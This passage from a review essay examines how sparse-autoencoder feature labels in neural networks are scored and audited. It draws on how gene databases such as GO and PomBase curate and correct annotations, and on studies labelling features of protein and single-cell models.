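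*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of detection. GPT-4o mini wrote a label for each feature based on up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly. A separate copy of the model then used the label to classify 100 other texts, of which 50 activated the feature at various strengths and 50 were random texts that did not. A score of 0.90 means it classified 90 of the 100 correctly, compared with about 50 by guessing.

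### Whether the scorer needs the label

A scorer could do well without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features. Neuronpedia had cut each activating text to 17 tokens around the token where the feature was most active, so that token was nearly always the ninth. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without reading the label or the text, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive texts. The language models that had read the label were right 83.8% of the time.

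Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the website's code. The rule's advantage depends partly on that reconstruction. If the marks in the inactive texts were placed at random instead, the rule would score 88.0%. But a rule that only counted the marks scored 96.9%, and that result doesn't depend on where the marks were placed.

The same study also provides the best defence of the scores. In the few cases where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake. Chen then cut new texts at random positions, which removed the clue, and had a commercial model simulate 49 features. The simulated activity had an average correlation with the real activity of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. The labels therefore contain information about the features, though a correlation of 0.331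 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity.

Language models also seem to be adequate substitutes for human scorers. *C²R* (2026), a study of a new training method for autoencoders, reports that GPT-5 mini's judgements matched those of human raters 97.3% of the time.

A bigger weakness is that a label's score depends heavily on which texts the researchers sample. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features repeatedly, drawing new random texts each time. For Pythia-160M, only about 18% of the variation in detection scores, and none of the variation in simulation scores, came from lasting differences between features. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as often as chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier, with the mean detection score staying between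 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text.

These figures could partly reflect that the features were all about equally easy to explain. Either way, a score from a single draw is a poor reason to trust one entry more than another. A catalogue that displays scores should average the scores from several draws and show how much they varied.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

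A good label might describe a pattern in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained autoencoders on both the random and original networks, and had a language model label and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

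In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random and trained networks overlapped. A control in which every word got a new random code each time it appeared scored close to chance, so the test could detect meaningless features. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer network.

The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network gives the same word the same code each time, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature for that word, and a language model can label it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas those in trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. They conclude that high average scores don't show that a dictionary has captured learned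 computation, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail to capture it.

Gerasimov and colleagues likewise obtained high detection scores from a GPT-2 with random weights, but when they changed the autoencoder's seed, the features did not reappear. Measuring how often a feature reappears across seeds can therefore reveal a problem that is not apparent from its label's score.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to a random starting direction, with a cosine of at least 0.8. Its labels scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it appears, because the encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature, could still learn freely. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values, only about 30%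 of features scored above 0.7, so detection scores do fall when the activity itself is close to random.

### Silent features and labels that are too broad

Random texts are a poor test of whether a label is too broad. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions watermelons, and a feature responds to only some of those mentions. If we sample 50 random texts on which the feature is inactive, the chance that any of them mentions watermelons is at most 0.5%, so the label "watermelons" would almost certainly get a high score.

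Tian and colleagues generated ten imitation texts for each feature, which can reveal such gaps. They did not use the feature's label to write the texts, because a failure could then have come from either the label or the feature. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) avoids written labels for the same reason.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million and could test 2,061 of them. Of these, 1,347 had a usual score of at least 0.9. But 82 of those high-scoring features (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth.

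The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human raters compared them with the originals without knowing where each had come from. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for actual examples. Most of the failures were therefore due to the features rather than the texts. The 6% figure may not hold for the whole dictionary, because the researchers had to exclude rare features and those that did not respond to shortened texts.

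Labels that are too broad pass for a similar reason. If the watermelon feature were labelled "fruit" and one text in 100 mentioned fruit, the scorer would make about one extra mistake for every 200 texts tested, lowering the score by half a percentage point.

Near misses are a much better test. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, have a language model write texts that fit a label and texts that are close to it but fall outside it. They then measure the feature's real activity:

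coverage = fitting texts that activate the feature ÷ all fitting texts

rejection = near misses that do not activate it ÷ all near misses

score = 2 × coverage × rejection ÷ (coverage + rejection)

The label "fruit" would have low coverage here, because texts about apples would not activate the feature. Liu and colleagues' program revises a label for up to ten rounds, which raised the average score on 100 features from 82.1% to 91.4%. The final score may be too favourable, because the program uses the same kind of test to guide its revisions. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to image models, using pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute.

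Some errors are visible only when someone compares two features. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined features from Gemma-2-9B. One feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked accurate when the expert read it separately from the other.

The experts reached final verdicts on 88, 85 and 106 features, and a program extended their judgements to all 16,384. By this method, 45% to 51% of the features had good explanations. That range is very uncertain because the program's verdicts agreed poorly with those in a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers had judged with help from a language model. A more informative result is that, of the features in the reference set with no coherent pattern, a rule based only on automatic scores accepted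 58% as well explained.

### Whether a label predicts an intervention

A label based on activating texts may also miss a feature's effect on the output, as with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' "trade war" feature. Liu and colleagues compared descriptions of input and output for 215 features where both were well supported, and found that their meanings differed in 70.7% of cases. One feature responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responded to the word "progress" and promoted British spellings. In most of the cases that differed, the two meanings were clearly related, as in the tourism example, so a label based on activating texts would be incomplete rather than misleading. A language model helped to sort the cases, and another model might classify some "same" pairs as "related", or the reverse.

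Better statistics about activity would not solve the problem. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observations of a network's ordinary activity do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. An intervention can push the activity in a direction it never takes on ordinary texts, and the observations contain no information about how the network would respond.

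One study tested predictions of whether switching off a feature would make an answer more or less likely. Predictions fitted to observed activity were correct in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activity, were correct in 91% to 97%. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature with the strongest statistical link to the answer hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

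Whole dictionaries show a similar gap. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders and compared their average label scores with how well their features steered a model's writing. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means the dictionary with the higher label score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The association disappeared when they chose only the features that most affected the model's next word.

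### Which errors each test misses

| Test | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Wrong overall strength, because correlation ignores scale |
| Detection | The right kind of text but the wrong word; broad labels; silent features |
| Fuzzing | Broad labels; silent features |
| New texts similar to known examples | Wrong labels, because the test doesn't use them |
| Texts written from the label, with near misses | A second, unrelated meaning that nobody thought to test |
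| Switching off or strengthening the feature | Wrong claims about what activates it |

None of these tests alone can show that a feature reflects something the network has learned. That requires a comparison with a random network.

Feature labels can have an error much like overprediction, the most common error in the audit of enzyme labels. An explainer that is given only the strongest examples may write "tight end" for a feature that also responds more weakly to other football positions. A more general label would be safer, as it would for an enzyme, but a label can also be too general, as "fruit" is for a feature that responds only to watermelons.

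### Designing an audit

Nobody has yet proposed the following audit as a whole. It combines the tests above with methods from the gene databases.

1. **Sample.** The auditors group the catalogue's labels by type of evidence and choose labels at random from each group.
2. **Describe without the label.** One set of judges sees texts that activate the feature at all strengths, along with some that don't, and writes a description. These judges never see the catalogue's label.
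3. **Write the test texts.** A language model writes fitting texts and near misses, half from the catalogue's label and half from the judges' description. Texts from the description can reveal a meaning that the label leaves out.
4. **Apply the label without the activity.** Other judges see the label but not the feature's activity, and mark which texts the label covers.
5. **Compare.** A computer measures the real activity. The label fails if the feature responds to fewer than 80% of the texts it covers or to more than 20% of the others. Liu and colleagues use the same limits.

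Labels that describe effects need a separate test, in which the auditors strengthen the feature and judges try to pick out the resulting text.

Kim and colleagues' study shows why the judges in step 2 shouldn't see the label. One expert read the machine-written explanations before the texts and later had to reverse three judgements. The other two formed their own view first and did not have this problem.

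The auditors would then repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. If 90% of labels passed for the trained network and 85% for the random one, the labels may well be accurate in both cases, but passing would be weak evidence that a feature reflects learning. Shuffling the labels between features would provide a second baseline, since nearly all the shuffled labels should fail.

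A blind contest could compare methods of writing labels. As in CAFA, teams would submit entries before the tests existed. The organisers would then write the test texts, choose the interventions and run the tests, all on the same day if they wished. They would need to limit the length of labels, or a team could submit a long list of every word that activates the feature. They should also enter the existing Neuronpedia labels and a rule like Chen's that ignores the label, to show how much the new methods add.

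### What the numbers would mean

Suppose the auditors test 400 randomly chosen labels and 40 fail. The estimated error rate is 10%, and the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.029

The true rate is therefore probably between 7% and 13%. But this average could hide a very bad group, as in this invented example:

| Evidence for the label | Share of catalogue | Labels tested | Wrong | Error rate |
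|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 80% | 320 | 16 | 5% |
| Output words only | 15% | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Copied from another dictionary | 5% | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| All labels | 100% | 400 | 40 | 10% |

A user who knew only the average would trust the copied labels far too much. The error rates of enolase enzyme families differed in a similar way, which their average did not show.

Twenty labels are also too few to measure the error rate precisely for the copied labels, the worst group. Their true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The auditors could instead test about 133 labels from each group and weight the results by each group's share of the catalogue. The margin of error would shrink to about 7 percentage points for the copied labels and hardly change for the whole catalogue, at about 3 points.

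Mistakes in the audit itself can matter more than the size of the sample. If it missed a fifth of the wrong labels and failed 5% of the right ones, a true error rate p would produce this failure rate:

0.80p + 0.05(1 − p)

A failure rate of 10% would then mean that only 6.7% of the labels were actually wrong. The auditors could estimate how often they miss errors by planting some subtly wrong labels, such as "fruit" for a watermelon feature, because shuffled labels would be too easy to catch. Estimating how often they fail a correct label is harder, because it requires features whose labels have already passed thorough testing.

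The human work would be modest. Kim and colleagues took about eight hours to judge their reference set of 233 features, or roughly two minutes per feature. At that speed, two judges would each need about 14 hours to describe all 400 features.

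## Review and correction by experts and the research community

An audit can estimate how many labels are wrong, but somebody then has to correct them and write the missing ones. In gene databases, a small number of curators do most of this work. The teams that run the databases have been looking for other people to help for more than twenty years.

### From a paper to an annotation

*An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA* (Camon, Barrell and colleagues, 2005) describes how curators at the European Bioinformatics Institute annotated human proteins with GO terms. A curator first chose a protein, giving priority to those that had no GO labels or were involved in disease. The curator then searched PubMed for the various names of the gene and protein, and used titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read. Confirming the species was often the hardest part. If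 the paper did not name it, the curator had to work it out from details in the methods section, such as the origin of a cell line.

The curator read the whole paper, marked the phrases that described a function, and chose matching GO terms. Three curators took a month to annotate 286 proteins from about 200 papers this way.

To measure their agreement, each of the three curators gave ten papers they had already annotated to a colleague, who annotated them again without seeing the first set of labels. The two curators chose the same term 39% of the time. In another 19% of cases, one curator's term was a broader or narrower version of the other's, and in 43% the terms were on different branches of the Gene Ontology (GO). But when all three reviewed the results together, they judged 94% of the labels correct. A curator working alone had found 72% of the valid labels.

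Most of the disagreement therefore came from omissions rather than mistakes. If two curators each independently find 72% of the valid terms, both will find the same 52%, and together they will find 92%. About 44% of the terms on their combined list will then come from only one curator, which is close to the 43% observed.

The test covered only 30 papers, and the curators were judging their own work, so 94% may be too high. Camon and colleagues think the variation depends on how well a paper's topic matches the curator's background, although the study that Balakrishnan and colleagues cite could not explain such differences by education or experience. Either way, the result supports merging two people's labels instead of choosing between them. A feature catalogue could do the same, though that is an inference from the gene study.

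### How much curators can handle

*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that GO's curators added experimental labels from roughly 15,000 papers between November 2022 and July 2025, raising the total from 996,903 to 1,135,364. The curators added more labels than this net increase, because they also removed some, for example when GO retired a term.

Curators of smaller databases struggle to keep up with new papers. By December 2025 the two curators of PomBase, the fission yeast database, had identified 7,035 papers with results about particular genes. They and the papers' authors had annotated 68% of these. In about two years they finished 364 papers, but another 311 papers needed annotation, so the backlog shrank by only 53, to 2,231. At that rate it would take more than 80 years to clear. Papers have also become more demanding to annotate. Carme and colleagues report that a typical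 small-scale study now covers three times as many genes as in 2000 and produces twice as many annotations.

### Authors who annotate their own papers

PomBase began asking authors to annotate their own papers in 2012. *Community curation in PomBase* (Lock, Harris and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. Software collects new fission yeast papers from PubMed every day, and a curator uses the abstracts to pick suitable ones. The corresponding author then receives a personal email, signed by a curator, with a link to Canto, an online tool. The author lists the genes studied and chooses a term and a type of evidence for each result. Canto hides nearly 15,000 GO terms that cannot apply to yeast, and its forms use familiar words such as "substrates" instead of curators' jargon. A PomBase curator checks every submission and often discusses it with the author.

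In 2013, 18% of the authors PomBase invited responded. The response rate had reached 50% by 2019 and was 57.2% in December 2025. PomBase sends most invitations within days of publication, because authors are most likely to respond in the first three months, and it sends reminders to those who don't reply. Some authors took part only after four or five reminders. The website names the people who annotated each paper, and authors can cite the work in grant applications as a way of sharing data. PomBase introduced these measures gradually and without a control group, so Lock and colleagues can't tell how much each one helped.

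The PomBase team saw no difference in accuracy between authors and curators, but authors were much less thorough. One author recorded a mutant as resistant to a chemical because it grew better than another mutant, but PomBase compares mutants with the normal strain, and by that standard the growth was ordinary. Authors also noticed curators' mistakes, such as a result attached to the wrong mutant. This comparison comes from routine checking, not a blind test, so it is only moderate evidence that authors are as accurate as curators.

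PomBase increasingly depends on authors, because falling funding has reduced the amount its staff can do:

| Year | Papers annotated by staff | Papers annotated wholly or partly by authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 822 | 80 |
| 2018 | 180 | 129 |
| 2022 | 67 | 65 |
| 2024 | 171 | 110 |
| 2025 (to 16 December) | 29 | 68 |

In *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation*, Karp (2016) doubts that such schemes save money. An author's time costs money too, and every author has to learn rules that a professional curator learns once. Authors may also repeat an error from their own paper that a fresh reader would have caught. Karp has a stake in the question because his group runs EcoCyc, a professionally curated database for the bacterium *E. coli*. PomBase's checks deal with part of his objection about quality but take up curators' time.

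Other databases ask authors for less. FlyBase, the fruit fly database, asked them only to list the genes and types of data in a new paper. About 44% responded, which saved two to three months of a curator's time each year. At WormBase, which covers the worm *C. elegans*, software fills in much of the form and authors check it. *WormBase in 2022* gives a response rate of about 26%. An easier task doesn't guarantee more replies. Fission yeast researchers may be unusually willing to respond because there are only about 2,000 of them, and in a 2013 survey 81% of respondents used PomBase at least weekly.

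### Open wikis and student contests

General appeals for help have done much worse. The *Saccharomyces* Genome Database built a submission tool after yeast biologists encouraged the idea at a conference, then withdrew it because biologists submitted so little. EcoCyc asked authors only to review annotations that its curators had written from their papers, but too few replied to make the requests worthwhile. EcoliWiki, which invited *E. coli* researchers to edit its pages, averaged 46 contributors a year from 2007 to 2010 but only 10 a year from 2013 to 2015.

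A project can have plenty of volunteers and still not produce usable annotations. The 6,830 editors of Wikipedia's Gene Wiki project wrote 1.42 million words about more than 10,000 human genes, but they wrote ordinary prose, which software can't analyse in the way it analyses GO terms.

*Crowdsourcing biocuration* (Ramsey, McIntosh et al., 2021) attributes the failures to academic incentives, since annotation does little for a scientist's funding or promotion. UniProt tries to give more credit through a portal where researchers can submit annotations from papers and have each contribution linked to their ORCID, a personal identifier.

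Ramsey and colleagues avoided the problem by having students annotate genes as part of a university course. In their contest, CACAO, teams earn points for correct annotations and for successfully challenging other teams' mistakes, and instructors judge the entries. Over eight years, 792 participants submitted 11,123 annotations, of which 4,913 entered GO. Fewer than half were accepted partly because the judges required each annotation to be new and to use the most specific term the cited paper supported.

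Participants averaged only about six accepted annotations each, and the contest needed 50 judges. It was most useful for annotating neglected organisms. Bacterial proteins account for 5% of GO's annotations but 30% of CACAO's, and students supplied nearly half of the annotations for viruses that infect bacteria. Their requests also led GO to create 49 new terms.

### Why known errors stay in the records

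GenBank and its European and Japanese partners are archives, so only the laboratory that submitted an entry can correct it. The rule preserves what the laboratory originally reported, but it also means that more volunteers can't fix an error if the laboratory has closed or has no reason to spend time on an old record.

Outdated copies and lost source records also hinder correction. Together, these obstacles probably help explain why 96% of the wrong enzyme labels that Schnoes and colleagues rechecked had not changed. Wrong labels can have serious consequences. Goudey and colleagues cite mislabelled sequences that led biologists to identify the wrong disease-causing microbe.

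The archives' experience suggests that a feature catalogue could preserve original labels without hiding later corrections. Anyone could attach a dated objection and its evidence to a label, and the entry would show both the label and the objection until a curator resolved the dispute.

### Uneven attention and uncertain funding

Curators can record only what biologists have studied, and biologists have studied some organisms far more than others. GO's reviewed labels inferred from gene family trees cover an average of 78% of vertebrate genes but only 43% of plant genes. Curators' priorities can add to the imbalance, for example when they favour genes linked to disease. PomBase tries to counter this by publishing a list of the 616 fission yeast genes whose role is unknown. It prioritises 123 of them because they also occur in humans and other mammals.

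Volunteers who choose which network features to review would probably pick striking ones. Assigning some features at random would give less striking ones a chance of review, though this too is an untested inference.

Curation costs far less than the research it records. In *How much does curation cost?*, Karp (2016) calculated that curation cost EcoCyc $219 per paper, or about 0.088% of the cost of the underlying research. At that price, curating GO's 15,000 papers would have cost about $3.3 million, although costs vary between databases. *Biocuration* cites an independent survey that valued the benefits of one institute's database services at more than 20 times their running costs.

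The databases have lost funding despite their low costs. The US National Institutes of Health cut EcoCyc's grant by 18% at its last renewal before 2016, and PomBase's funding has fallen over the past decade. In 2026, Genes to Genomes, the Genetics Society of America's blog, described the funding of 12 biological databases and collections as "unstable and decreasing". TAIR, the *Arabidopsis* database, lost its grant and now charges for subscriptions. Karp knew of no database that scientists had rescued by volunteering to curate it.

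### A million features at five minutes each

Reviewing every feature in a large dictionary would take far more labour than any of these schemes has attracted. Reviewing a million features at five minutes each would take 83,333 hours, or about 46 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. Having two people review each feature independently would take about 93 person-years.

The five-minute figure is an assumption, and the real time would depend heavily on the task. *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration* reports a test in which reviewing a paper mainly about chemicals and diseases took 4.2 minutes on average, compared with about 20 minutes for the database's usual papers. A feature with one obvious meaning might take even less time to review, but testing its effect on the network's output would take longer.

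UniProt's curators have reviewed only about 0.4% of its proteins. The same share of a million neural network features would be 4,000, which one person could review in about ten weeks. Experts could therefore check a useful selection, but most labels would still depend on automated methods.

### Language models as curators

Text-mining programs were once far too inaccurate for this work. In a contest that Camon and colleagues helped to judge in 2003 and 2004, programs that had to find GO terms in papers were right only 10% to 20% of the time. One problem was that their training examples linked each GO term to a whole paper without marking the relevant passage. PomBase has since recorded the supporting text or figure for 19,719 annotations and offers them as a test set for AI systems.

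Language models do much better, but their errors can be hard to spot. *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (2023) tested whether three models could write definitions for terms recently added to GO and eight other vocabularies. The researchers gave each model the term's name, its relations to other terms, and similar existing terms as examples. Curators and editors then scored the definitions from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones people had written.

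| Writer | Accuracy | Overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Human curators | 4.33 | 4.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.06 | 3.63 |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| A small open model | 3.78 | 3.39 |

A score of 3 was acceptable, so all three models passed on average. The evaluators who were least confident in their judgement scored the best model's definitions as highly as the human ones, but the gap between the two sets of scores widened steadily as confidence rose, with a correlation of 0.973. GO's staff concluded that only the more expert curators noticed the subtle errors. However, the study measured the evaluators' confidence, which may differ from their expertise.

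Giving GPT-4 the curators' online discussions about terms raised its accuracy score on three vocabularies from 4.04 to 4.24, still below the human score of 4.44. When GPT-4 proposed broader terms to place a new term under, about 89% of its proposals matched the existing vocabulary, but it found only 44% of the existing links.

These models are now several generations old, so their scores don't indicate how well current models would perform. In late 2025, GO's staff were still evaluating their newer AI agent for drafting terms and reported no results. PomBase plans to use AI to extract annotations from papers, but its curators will review each one before adding it.

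The link between confidence and error detection matters for feature catalogues because nobody has an expert's familiarity with most features. A reviewer who only reads an automatic explanation may detect errors as poorly as the least confident evaluators, which is another reason to measure the feature's activity on new texts.

### A proposal for continuous review

Researchers already correct one another's claims about neural networks, but often in places where few people will look. Lan and colleagues describe a researcher who retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit with another method and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original effect. This result appeared in a comment under a blog post.

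Lan and colleagues want a shared platform to supplement peer review, where researchers can post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and unfinished experiments at any time. Users could comment on a single graph or choice of measurement and continue work that others had abandoned. When the same lesson kept appearing, users could propose it as a guideline and debate it on a page that linked to the evidence.

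The platform would also trace what each claim depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the software could mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. This would address the problem of untraceable copies in gene databases, provided that researchers recorded the links. AI agents could help trace the links and rerun experiments, with people checking their conclusions.

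Reviewers might catch a poorly chosen measure, as in this imagined audit. A hospital uses a model to decide whether a patient's symptoms suggest a heart attack, and a study claims to have found the components responsible. The auditors reproduce its main results but notice that it measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they measure how strongly the model prefers "urgent" to "non urgent", several of the components the study identified have little effect or the opposite effect. The study's central claim therefore fails, although the experiment was otherwise sound.

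Lan and colleagues respond to several objections. To the view that a method is good enough if it works in practice, they reply that somebody still has to define "works" and test it under realistic conditions. To address fears that standards would restrict research or be too hard to write, they propose minimal rules that the community can change. Studies that can't follow the rules would include a statement of uncertainty. They also argue that starting early would reveal disagreements, and that general methods such as activation patching will last even if particular techniques don't.

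These are reasonable answers, but participation is a bigger problem. The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on active ones. They hope to attract people with public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions, and they point to lively discussion on the forum LessWrong. But gene databases got little from open invitations, even when biologists said they liked the idea. PomBase's experience suggests asking each new study's authors directly, soon after publication, and paying someone to check what they submit. Lan and colleagues do not propose this.

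Biologists also have a more conventional way to get credit for small results. *microPublication Biology* publishes peer-reviewed articles with a single figure, including negative results and replications, and PubMed lists them. By December 2025 it had published 53 articles on fission yeast. A similar journal for neural network research could reward contributors who gain little from a profile on a new website.

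The proposal mainly concerns studies and their claims, and mentions a database of features only in passing. The objection that the field moves too fast applies more strongly to such a database, because labels for one dictionary lose much of their value once developers replace the model, while PomBase's annotations from 2012 still describe the same yeast genes. Experts might therefore do better to spend most of their time on tests, vocabulary and instructions for automatic labelling, which they could reuse for the next model. This suggestion is an inference from how quickly dictionaries become outdated, and no catalogue has tried it.

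## A direct trial: labelling the features of biological models from gene databases

Neural networks trained on proteins or cells take as input proteins and genes that curators have spent decades labelling. These labels are close to a reference list of what the networks' features ought to represent, which nobody has for a chatbot. Researchers can therefore compare a feature with Swiss-Prot records or GO terms without first asking a language model what the feature seems to mean.

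Most of this work uses protein language models, which learn by predicting hidden amino acids in millions of sequences. An autoencoder trained on such a model computes each feature's activity at every amino acid, just as one trained on a text model does at every token.

### Matching a feature to protein records

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. Each layer has 320 neurons, and each dictionary has 10,240 features. They matched features to Swiss-Prot in five steps:

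1. Take 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and mark which annotations cover each amino acid, such as "zinc finger" or "signal peptide". This gave 433 concepts to test.
2. Scale each feature so that its highest activity is 1, and count it as "on" wherever its activity exceeds a threshold. Simon and Zou tried five thresholds, from 0 to 0.8.
3. Compare the places where the feature is on with the places that each concept covers, and calculate a score, F1.
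4. Using half of the proteins, keep the threshold with the best score for each pair of feature and concept.
5. Accept the match only if its score is above 0.5 on that half and again on the other half.

F1 combines two measures by the same formula as CAFA's F-measure:

precision = amino acids where the feature is on and the concept applies ÷ all amino acids where the feature is on

recall = annotated regions where the feature is on at least once ÷ all annotated regions

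Recall is counted by whole region because features are often narrower than the annotations. One feature was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It was never active outside such a domain. Its recall was 1 when counted by region but only 0.011 when counted by amino acid.

Testing on the second half of the proteins guards against chance matches. Comparing 433 concepts with 10,240 features at five thresholds makes about 22 million comparisons per layer, and some will look good by luck. Most of those should fail on new proteins. However, related proteins can fall into both halves, which weakens the check.

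A score of 0.5 is also a lenient standard. A feature with perfect recall can reach it even if two thirds of the places where it is active lie outside the labelled concept. Simon and Zou describe three features that all matched the barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins that import nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. One responded almost only to these receptors and scored 0.998. The other two responded to barrel-shaped proteins more generally but still scored 0.793 and 0.611. Giving all three the same label would be overprediction, the main error in the audit of enzyme labels.

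### What the protein studies found

In the best layer, Simon and Zou found 2,548 features that matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, and the neurons up to 15. When they shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model, no feature matched a concept, although hundreds each responded to a single type of amino acid. This test separated trained from random networks much more clearly than the label scores for language models did.

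The share of features with a label is less certain. A count of 2,548 labelled features would be a quarter of the dictionary, but the same paper reports a share below 20%. Its methods section describes counting pairs of features and concepts, so a feature that matched two concepts may have been counted twice.

Features from a larger network match more of the database's concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the same method to 476 concepts and found matches for 233 of them in the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, compared with 72 to 95 in the 8-million-parameter version.

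Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, also trained autoencoders on ESM-2's summary of each whole protein. Many of the resulting features were closely associated with GO terms, which ranged from very general to very specific. GO's multiple levels of detail suit this range, since a single level would fit some features badly. Like Simon and Zou, they found features easier to interpret than neurons.

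In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) investigated which features are reliable enough to annotate proteins with. They compared features with more than 20 annotation sources, checked whether the regions that activate a feature have similar three-dimensional shapes, and had a language model write descriptions. The shape comparison needs no existing label, so it can also support a feature that matches nothing in a database. In unannotated proteins known only from DNA collected in the environment, 615 of the 10,240 features (6%) consistently activated on regions with similar shapes.

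The most recent of these studies, *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026), trained a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures and then to answer questions about what proteins do. While predicting a structure, the model computes and stores a record of each amino acid, which it reads when it answers questions. Lu and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on these records and compared the features with 562 concepts for amino acids and 8,714 for whole proteins.

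A feature got a label only if it predicted the concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size. Under this rule, 13.7% of the features got a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain. About 1% are specific to a kind of amino acid, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone, a molecule that carries electrons in respiration.

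### Matching a feature to a set of genes

Single-cell models take a different kind of input. Geneformer, for example, reads a list of one cell's active genes, ranked by activity, so each token is a gene. Researchers match the features of these models to sets of genes, because a feature can't overlap with part of a protein.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active on average and compared them with gene sets from five databases, including GO and KEGG. Fisher's exact test gives the probability p of an overlap at least as large as the one observed if the 20 genes were drawn at random.

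Testing so many sets would produce many false matches at the usual limit of 0.05, so Kendiukhov used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the m results from the smallest p to the largest, finds the last position i that satisfies the condition below, and accepts every result up to that position:

pᵢ ≤ 0.05 × i ÷ m

On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted matches should then be false.

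Geneformer's 18 layers had 82,525 live features, meaning they were active at least once in a sample of new data. Of these, 43,241 (52.4%) matched at least one gene set. In scGPT, another single-cell model, 31.0% did.

The 5% limit applies to matches, not features. Geneformer's features had 336,067 matches in total, so up to about 16,800 could be false. Most of these may belong to features that also have true matches, but a feature whose only match is false still counts as labelled.

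For some features, Kendiukhov also tested whether the label predicts which genes the feature affects. He switched off 50 well-labelled features in one layer of Geneformer, one at a time, and compared the change in the model's output for genes that fit the label with the change for all other genes. The median ratio of the first change to the second was 2.36, and the ratio exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 features. The same test on scGPT gave a median of 0.98, meaning the two changes were about equal. Kendiukhov attributes this to the test, which had to give every gene the same placeholder activity.

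### Pathways without regulation

Genes in one pathway tend to be active together, so a network can learn to group them without learning which gene controls which. Kendiukhov tested for knowledge of these control relationships with data from an experiment that turned down one gene at a time in living cells. He used 100 of these genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors.

Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the features that changed corresponded to known target genes for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. An autoencoder trained on cells from more tissues raised the number to 5. Five factors gained a match and three lost one, so the increase looks more like noise than improvement.

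Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer and not in the autoencoder. That may be right. But although the study found little regulatory knowledge in Geneformer, it could easily have missed some, because it used 20 cells per gene, only two or three features typically responded, and the database of known targets is far from complete.

*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2024) tested autoencoders on simulated cell data generated from known hidden causes. The autoencoder features recovered the measured values and the variables directly behind them almost perfectly, but no single feature represented one of the original causes. A gene-set label may therefore correctly describe which genes rise and fall together but be wrong about what controls them.

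### Why the percentages can't be compared

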